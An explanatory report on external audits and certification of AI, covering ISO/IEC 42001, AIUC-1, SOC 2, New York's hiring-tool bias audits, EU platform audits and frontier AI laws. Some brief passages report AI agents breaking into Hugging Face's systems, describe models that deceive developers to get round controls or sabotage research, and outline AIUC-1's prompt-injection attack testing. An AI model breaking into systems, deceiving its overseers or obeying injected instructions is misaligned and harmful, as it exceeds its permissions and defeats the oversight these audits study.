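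Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. The company must correct a major one, and the certifier must verify the correction before granting the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a smaller audit in each of the first two years and reassesses the whole system in the third. Between audits, the company must promptly report changes that could affect the system. The rules give new owners and new managers as examples, but don't mention a new model.

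Auditors look at only a sample of the evidence, and they have to state this in their report. Suppose a company made 200 decisions to release or update a product, and staff skipped a required safety review in 10 of them. An auditor who examined 10 decisions at random would have a 59 percent chance of missing every skipped review. The Isle of Man technology group Dynascale passed its 2026 audit with no nonconformities, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). That is a good result, but there could still be problems in the evidence the auditors didn't examine.

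### Who certifies the certifiers

For the bodies that accredit certifiers, ISO/IEC (2025) published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra rules for firms that certify AI management systems.

Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of training and some practice at auditing other management systems. During a transition period, experience auditing information security instead of AI can qualify someone to lead an audit team. These requirements seem adequate for examining a shop's chatbot, but they are weak preparation for judging whether a frontier developer's tests could detect a model that sabotages research.

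The rules on conflicts of interest are stronger. A certifier can't advise a client on AI management, security or risk, or carry out the client's internal audits. If the client withholds confidential material, the certifier must decide whether it can still audit properly, and refuse to go ahead if it can't. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

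Every certificate must include a statement that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products as certified. A company can therefore advertise its management system as certified, but not its chatbot.

### Reading Anthropic's certificate

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced "accredited certification" of "our AI management system" under ISO/IEC 42001:2023. "Accredited" means that the ANSI National Accreditation Board had recognised the certifier, Schellman, as competent, not that the board had examined Anthropic. The standard has no pass mark for models. The management system is the way Anthropic organises its work, so the certificate isn't a verdict on Claude.

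Anthropic also listed four key elements of the system, each of which leaves important safety questions open:

| What Anthropic lists | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Policies and processes for ethical, secure and accountable AI | Would the policies stop the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon? |
| Rigorous testing and monitoring | Which models does the company test, how do they score, and what does the monitoring miss? |
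| Appropriate information for users and others | Who decides what is appropriate, and what does the company leave out? |
| Established roles, responsibilities and oversight | Can the people responsible for safety delay a launch, and have they ever done so? |

The most important part of a certificate is its scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, gives the standard and a date but not the models, offices or activities the certificate covers. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products and directs users of its consumer plans to a different page, but this doesn't prove that the consumer products are outside the scope. A customer who needs to know the exact scope should ask for the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its online Trust Center, and for the statement of applicability.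 The main questions are whether the scope includes the training of new models and whether it includes models that only staff use.

ServiceNow, which sells business software, limits its certificate to the management system behind ServiceNow AI, including tools that use other companies' models. The certificate therefore covers how ServiceNow uses those models, but not how their developers trained them. Microsoft's certificate covers its Azure AI Foundry Models, which include models from OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. That certificate applies to Microsoft's management of the service and doesn't certify OpenAI.

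Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes such certificates as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". This overstates what they show if readers take it to include the danger thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy and follows it without deciding whether the policy is strict enough. In February 2026, 13 months after announcing its certificate, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of its competitors. The standard doesn't require such a pledge, so a company can withdraw one and remain certified.

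### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to examining the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to *axigetik*, an AWS Marketplace listing for a consultancy that helps companies prepare. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

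According to Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, looking for made-up answers, leaks of private data, unsafe use of tools and other harmful behaviour. One such attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. An independent auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

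Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accountants, says certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. That many scenarios can provide useful evidence, since an agent that passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure would probably fail fewer than once in 1,000 similar trials. Quarterly tests are also much better than annual ones for a product that may change every week, although a faulty update could still go unnoticed for nearly three months.

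But AIUC helps clients repair their systems and then tests the repairs, a role that ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid a certifier to combine with its audits. A separate auditor makes the final decision, which reduces the conflict of interest, but that auditor relies partly on AIUC's tests. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a website about software quality, cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company. Schellman, however, names the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as partners in developing it. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it too had become an accredited assessor.

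AIUC-1 also does not cover everything a frontier developer builds. A certificate for an agent sold to businesses would not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### SOC 2 and the insurers

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to offer its certificate alongside a SOC 2 examination. The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

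Companies that handle other businesses' data often use SOC 2 to show that they do so carefully. An accounting firm examines the company's controls and reports its opinion of them. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists the possible subjects as security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Type 2 reports describe the auditor's tests and any failures, so a customer learns much more from them than from a certificate, but companies usually share them only in confidence.

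Pairing SOC 2 audits with AIUC-1's tests makes sense because each covers a weakness of the other. A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that only authorised staff can change an agent's instructions, but not check whether a stranger can trick the agent with an email, which AIUC-1's tests can reveal. The accountants who carry out SOC 2 audits belong to an established profession with its own discipline. They must be independent "in both fact and appearance", according to a comment on professional standards submitted to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator.

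| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages AI | How a company protects and processes data | How an AI agent behaves, and the controls around it |
| Main evidence | Documents, interviews, records | Tests of controls | Attacks on the agent, plus a review of controls |
| Frequency | Yearly visits, full audit every three years | Usually yearly | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly |
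| Result | Certificate | Report with an opinion | Certificate |

The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. It opened a public consultation in October (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026), and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents, which could give it a reason to test them honestly. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The insurer's expected cost is $20,000 a year. If the safeguards required for a certificate halve the risk, the insurer can charge about $10,000 a year less, and that saving might pay for the audit. If the certificate is worthless, the insurer loses money on the discount. *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that insurers already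 increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set premiums and terms.

This incentive works best when the organisation that judges the agent also bears the loss. It is weak for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million loses the same amount whether an accident does $10 million of damage or $10 billion. The insurer therefore has good reason to worry about leaked customer records, but much less reason to pay for research into whether a model could cause a disaster.

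### Do certified firms behave differently?

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in December 2023, so the best evidence comes from older management standards. ISO 14001, for environmental management, similarly requires a company to have policies, targets, records and internal audits, but doesn't set a limit on pollution.

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations (*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, 2005). Their second paper that year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified facilities also reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Well-run facilities may be keener to get certified, which could make certification look more effective than it is. The researchers adjusted for each facility's past record and used statistical methods to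 address this, but such methods are less reliable than assigning certificates at random.

These results are encouraging, but the management systems helped facilities keep to limits that environmental laws had already set. A frontier developer mostly sets its own limits, so better compliance may mean only that it follows a weak policy more consistently.

Certified firms also differ in how thoroughly they put a standard into practice. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that some facilities certified to ISO 14001 used it in their daily work, while others did little beyond what they needed to get the certificate. Facilities that implemented it well had better environmental performance afterwards than those that implemented it badly, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell them apart.

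Evidence on harm to people is weaker still. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

### Breast implants with a certified quality system

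The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly certification can fail. Under the EU rules of the time, an approved outside body had to check the company's quality system before PIP could sell its silicone implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland checked the system and approved it.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland didn't examine the implants or PIP's business records, which might have revealed that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made.

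French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British expert review found in 2012 that these implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants, but it found no evidence that they caused cancer. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the certifier should have done. In February 2017 the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that certifiers' involvement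 was meant to protect patients, but that when patients could claim damages depended on national law.

The ruling was a sensible reading of the existing rules, but it exposed a serious flaw in them. A certifier had to investigate signs of trouble, but it could do its routine checks in a way that made those signs easy for a manufacturer to hide. The EU has since required certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

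Under NABCB's checklist, AI certifiers carry out routine audits on agreed dates, as under the old system, though they may visit unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change. AIUC-1 tests working agents, which is closer to opening an implant to check its contents.

PIP's managers were criminals, and most companies that seek certificates are not. But even an honest AI developer could get a certificate while making a dangerous model, if the procedure it followed failed to detect the danger.

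### The case for routine

Defenders of management standards can reply that many accidents have more ordinary causes than fraud or an undetectable danger. For example, nobody may have known who was responsible for a safeguard, or staff may have reported a problem that no one followed up. BSI's *AI management system certification* (2024), a brochure from a large certifier, argues that a management system enforces accountability. A company that has to name the person who approves each release and record the decision will find it harder to leave a problem unresolved, and investigators can trace the decision if something goes wrong.

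Vanta, which sells compliance software, says its own audit led it to combine its policies into one system and assess the impact of each AI feature separately. Vanta profits when other companies seek certificates, so it isn't a neutral source, but the changes it describes are specific and are the kind the standard is meant to produce.

Even imperfect certificates can be useful, because many buyers have no realistic alternative. A hotel that wants software to plan its staff's shifts can't send experts to examine every supplier, but it can look up a certificate in a public list such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* and then ask what it covers. Desai argues that standards must remain affordable for smaller developers, since a process only the largest companies can afford would leave much of the market unchecked.

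Openlayer, which sells AI testing software, says an initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit costs $5,000 to $30,000 or more and certification takes 6 to 12 months. Even $30,000 is a tenth of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, the most basic kind that Brundage and colleagues proposed for frontier developers. Thirty thousand dollars may be a sensible price for checking a small company that builds scheduling software on someone else's model, but it is far too little to establish whether a new frontier model is dangerous.

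## Audits required by law in hiring and on large online platforms

A company can usually decline an audit because of its cost or risk. Two laws remove this choice for certain companies, and both have been in force long enough to show results. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

### What New York City requires

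The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Such a tool might score CVs or rank candidates by how well their cover letters match the job. The law covers jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

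The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the tool from a software company. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the software company or have a financial interest in either. But the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

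Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the results for each group and the source of the data. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

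selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants for interview and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the selection rates are 60 and 40 percent, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. The auditor has to calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

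American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares how many people in each group scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the women's impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers and 70 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.43.

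Auditors may also combine data from several employers and different types of job. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants for office jobs, and does the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two types of job, the combined ratio of selection rates is 1.0, even though the tool would fail the four-fifths rule for each type. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

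### 391 employers and 18 audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched each site for up to half an hour, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from 11.

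This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might send its notices by email, might have put its audit somewhere the students didn't look, or might have decided that the law didn't apply to it. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a human's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one need an audit, because it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor.

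Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the numbers may differ elsewhere in the job market, but they would be just as hard to interpret.

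Employers also have a good reason to keep a bad audit result private, because it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's penalties would be at most $547,500 a year, which may be much less than the cost of a lawsuit. In a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

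### What the published audits leave out

The audits that Wright and colleagues found looked reassuring, because only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. The example in the city's rules has 23. If 9 in every 386 ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, about 40 percent of audits that size will contain at least one low ratio.

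Many of the ratios are also unreliable, which is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and the city doesn't let auditors fill the gaps by guessing. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, and 50 percent of the most-selected group. The published ratio would be 0.8. But if another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would be 0.53.

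Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information and found that 70 percent of the ratios could actually have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits hardly tested the tool, so their results are useless as evidence of how it treats real people. If there isn't enough data on real applicants, an auditor may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for its quality. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

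### Complaints that never arrived

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and found that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer.

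The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence. These companies had at least published an audit, so they were probably not the least compliant.

The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to handle complaints better, consult its own technology experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools. However, it refused to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the ones the Comptroller had identified. It blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is unconvincing,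 because an agency that loses most complaints and doesn't look for violations is unlikely to find such evidence. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now. More staff will make little difference to enforcement of Local Law 144, though, unless some of them investigate employers that publish nothing.

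The law changed some employers' conduct even without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had avoided the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, since human recruiters also discriminate and no law requires them to publish impact ratios. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design makes it impossible to tell whether discrimination has gone up or down.

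### Europe's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates each one by name. A platform can challenge its designation in court, but it can't decide for itself that these duties don't apply.

Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to Google's (2025) response to an audit. Each company also chooses its auditor. The auditor checks whether the company meets many separate duties, such as handling reports of illegal content and explaining how the platform recommends posts, and gives an opinion on each: positive, positive with comments, or negative.

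If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor has to recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to produce an "audit implementation report", in which it sets out what it will do or justifies not following the recommendations. The Commission can use the audits, but it decides for itself whether a platform has broken the law. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover.

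Nineteen companies published the first round of audits at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The second round followed a year later but did not include reports for the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

KPMG (2026) compared the opinions in the two rounds:

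| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms and has an interest in showing that audits work. Its percentages add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to leave out every duty on which the auditor declined to give an opinion. That could make the trend misleading. For example, if auditors gave 100 opinions one year, 11 of them negative, and withheld 5 of those 11 the next year, the negative share would fall from 11 percent to about 6 percent (6 of 95) without any platform improving.

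### Auditing a duty with no benchmark

The DSA's most ambitious duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections. No agreed test exists for whether a platform has done enough. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors mostly checked procedures and paperwork, such as whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to some remedy.

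A platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature that could seriously affect them. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after skipping this step. At least three first-round audits recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. None of the three named a feature that should have been assessed. To do that, the auditor would have had to decide how serious an effect must be before an assessment is required.

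Auditors had some reason to be cautious, because neither the law nor the Commission had given them a clear threshold. But their approach left each platform largely free to set the standard for its own audit. The campaign group Liberties later compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

### X replaces its auditor

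X, formerly Twitter, was the only platform to receive negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round of audits. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its use of data but didn't provide it.

FTI also criticised X's reasoning about its policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI argued that leaving the posts up could also increase risk, and that X should have assessed both effects.

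X refused to carry out the recommendations, saying that the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might reach a different conclusion from FTI. This reason might justify delaying an expensive redesign, but it doesn't explain why X couldn't produce a document it said it had.

For the second round, X hired a different auditor, BDO. The change isn't suspicious in itself, since some other EU laws require companies to change auditors regularly. BDO belongs to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors in many cases not to give an opinion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. In the report that X (2025) published, BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation, whereas the previous auditor had given a negative opinion.

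### Auditors and the Commission

The audits are hard to check against what the Commission later found at the same platforms, because auditors tended to withhold their opinions where the Commission suspected a violation. In the first round, they withheld opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

In June 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had breached its duty to assess and limit the risks from illegal products. The auditor had not wrongly cleared AliExpress, but it had not given any warning either.

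The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It had not yet reached a decision on systemic risk when Albert wrote later that month. The fine therefore doesn't show that FTI was right about X's risk assessments, although both FTI and the Commission found serious failings at X.

Auditors justify their silence by saying that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. This reason is weak, because an auditor can give an opinion on the available evidence and state its limits. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is more understandable, and legal protection for honest mistakes would help here too.

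### Four design choices

The two laws differ most in who decides whether a company needs an audit, but they share some weaknesses:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer | The Commission |
| Is there a standard to fail? | Not for the audit's results | Yes, but the duties on systemic risk are vague |
| Who checks the auditors? | Nobody does so routinely | Nobody approves them in advance |
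| Who enforces the law? | A city department, mostly after complaints | The Commission, on its own initiative |

The EU's approach of designating by name the companies that need an audit is better where there are only a few large companies, as with frontier AI developers. New York couldn't easily do this for thousands of employers, but it could require every large employer to declare whether it uses automated hiring tools and, if it considers them exempt, to explain why. A false declaration would then be a violation that the city could prove.

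New York could easily add a pass mark to its audits, but a strict minimum ratio of 0.8 has drawbacks. In a small group, a few unlucky rejections could push the ratio below the limit. Employers could also choose whichever data produced the best result. Under a safer rule, a low ratio would trigger an investigation, followed by a ban if the employer couldn't justify the difference. Systemic risk has no equivalent number, so the Commission would need to publish examples of risk assessments it considers inadequate.

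Someone needs to recheck a sample of the audits under both laws, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The Comptroller's review showed that rechecking can reveal a lot even without new testing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. They had seen employers and auditors post new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. A public archive would preserve those results and make it easier to spot an auditor that never finds a problem.

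Stronger enforcement would help in New York, but the European experience suggests that it isn't enough by itself. The European Commission can investigate and impose large fines, yet its investigations gave auditors a reason not to give an opinion. The EU could require auditors to give one even during an investigation. It could also require a platform that changes auditors to have the new one follow up on every unresolved negative finding.

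## What laws and regulators demand of frontier developers

From weakest to strongest, laws can make a frontier developer publish its safety plans, make it accept an outside evaluation, let officials inspect it, or let officials stop a model. Most American law now in force requires only publication. But the US government has used export rules, rather than an AI safety law, to force one company to withdraw its best models.

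### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53 was the first American law of its kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, while the Trump administration and leading Republicans were calling for a pause on state AI laws (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025).

The main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They concern "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties in its September analysis of the bill. A large developer must:

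- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and justify any important change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far third parties took part in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models that only its staff use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
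- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish them for doing so

The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 sets no safety standard. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the company could probably comply by writing that it rarely does. The law's main strength is that it makes a company's own promises legally binding, as in the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

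### The audit that disappeared

California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026, according to Legal Dive. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

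The audit returned in a weaker form the following summer. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a yearly audit to SB 53, to check whether a developer followed its own framework. The duty would have started only in 2030, so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. By September the clause was gone. The committee explained that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, who included several technology trade groups. The audit was not the only loss:

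| | Earlier drafts in 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| When must a developer report stolen model weights? | Always | Only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| When must it report losing control of a model? | After death, injury or financial damage | Only after death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
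| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The narrower definition of an incident matters for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems. That probably counts as the kind of damage the July draft covered, but the agents don't seem to have injured anyone. Under the final law, OpenAI would probably have to report such an attack only under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. Even that clause applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so a company could dispute whether it had to report an attack.

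New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally passed a stronger bill, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated lower fines and the removal of the ban. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

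### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The law takes effect in 2028 and lets the companies commission the audits themselves.

On 9 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's office called these the country's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But de Boer notes in *California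 Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that neither law yet requires anyone to audit a model, and that the registry doesn't have to be fully running until 1 January 2029.

It makes sense to set standards for auditors before requiring audits. New York City required audits of hiring software without first setting such standards, and some of those audits hardly tested the tools. But a registry of auditors has little effect if developers don't have to use it, and more than two years is a long wait when AI changes so quickly.

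California's proposed Assure Act would add the missing duty to have third-party safety auditors. They would work inside the developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, as Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would make compulsory what Anthropic and OpenAI have begun voluntarily, and it could fix the main weakness of their programmes if the final text prevents a company from dismissing auditors it dislikes. The audit requirement may not survive, since a similar clause in SB 53 lasted less than two months.

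### What Europe leaves to the developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves much of the checking to the companies. The maker of a system for a high-risk use, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most of these uses, the maker does this alone by checking its own quality system and technical documents and then signing a declaration. An outside body must take part mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers haven't fully applied official technical standards, and for products like medical devices, for which older safety laws already require an outside check.

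The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require an outside auditor for these models, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of each large platform.

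The requirement to involve outsiders comes from the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model for systemic risks. It doesn't need the independent evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a proper risk assessment. It can also proceed without them if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when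 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

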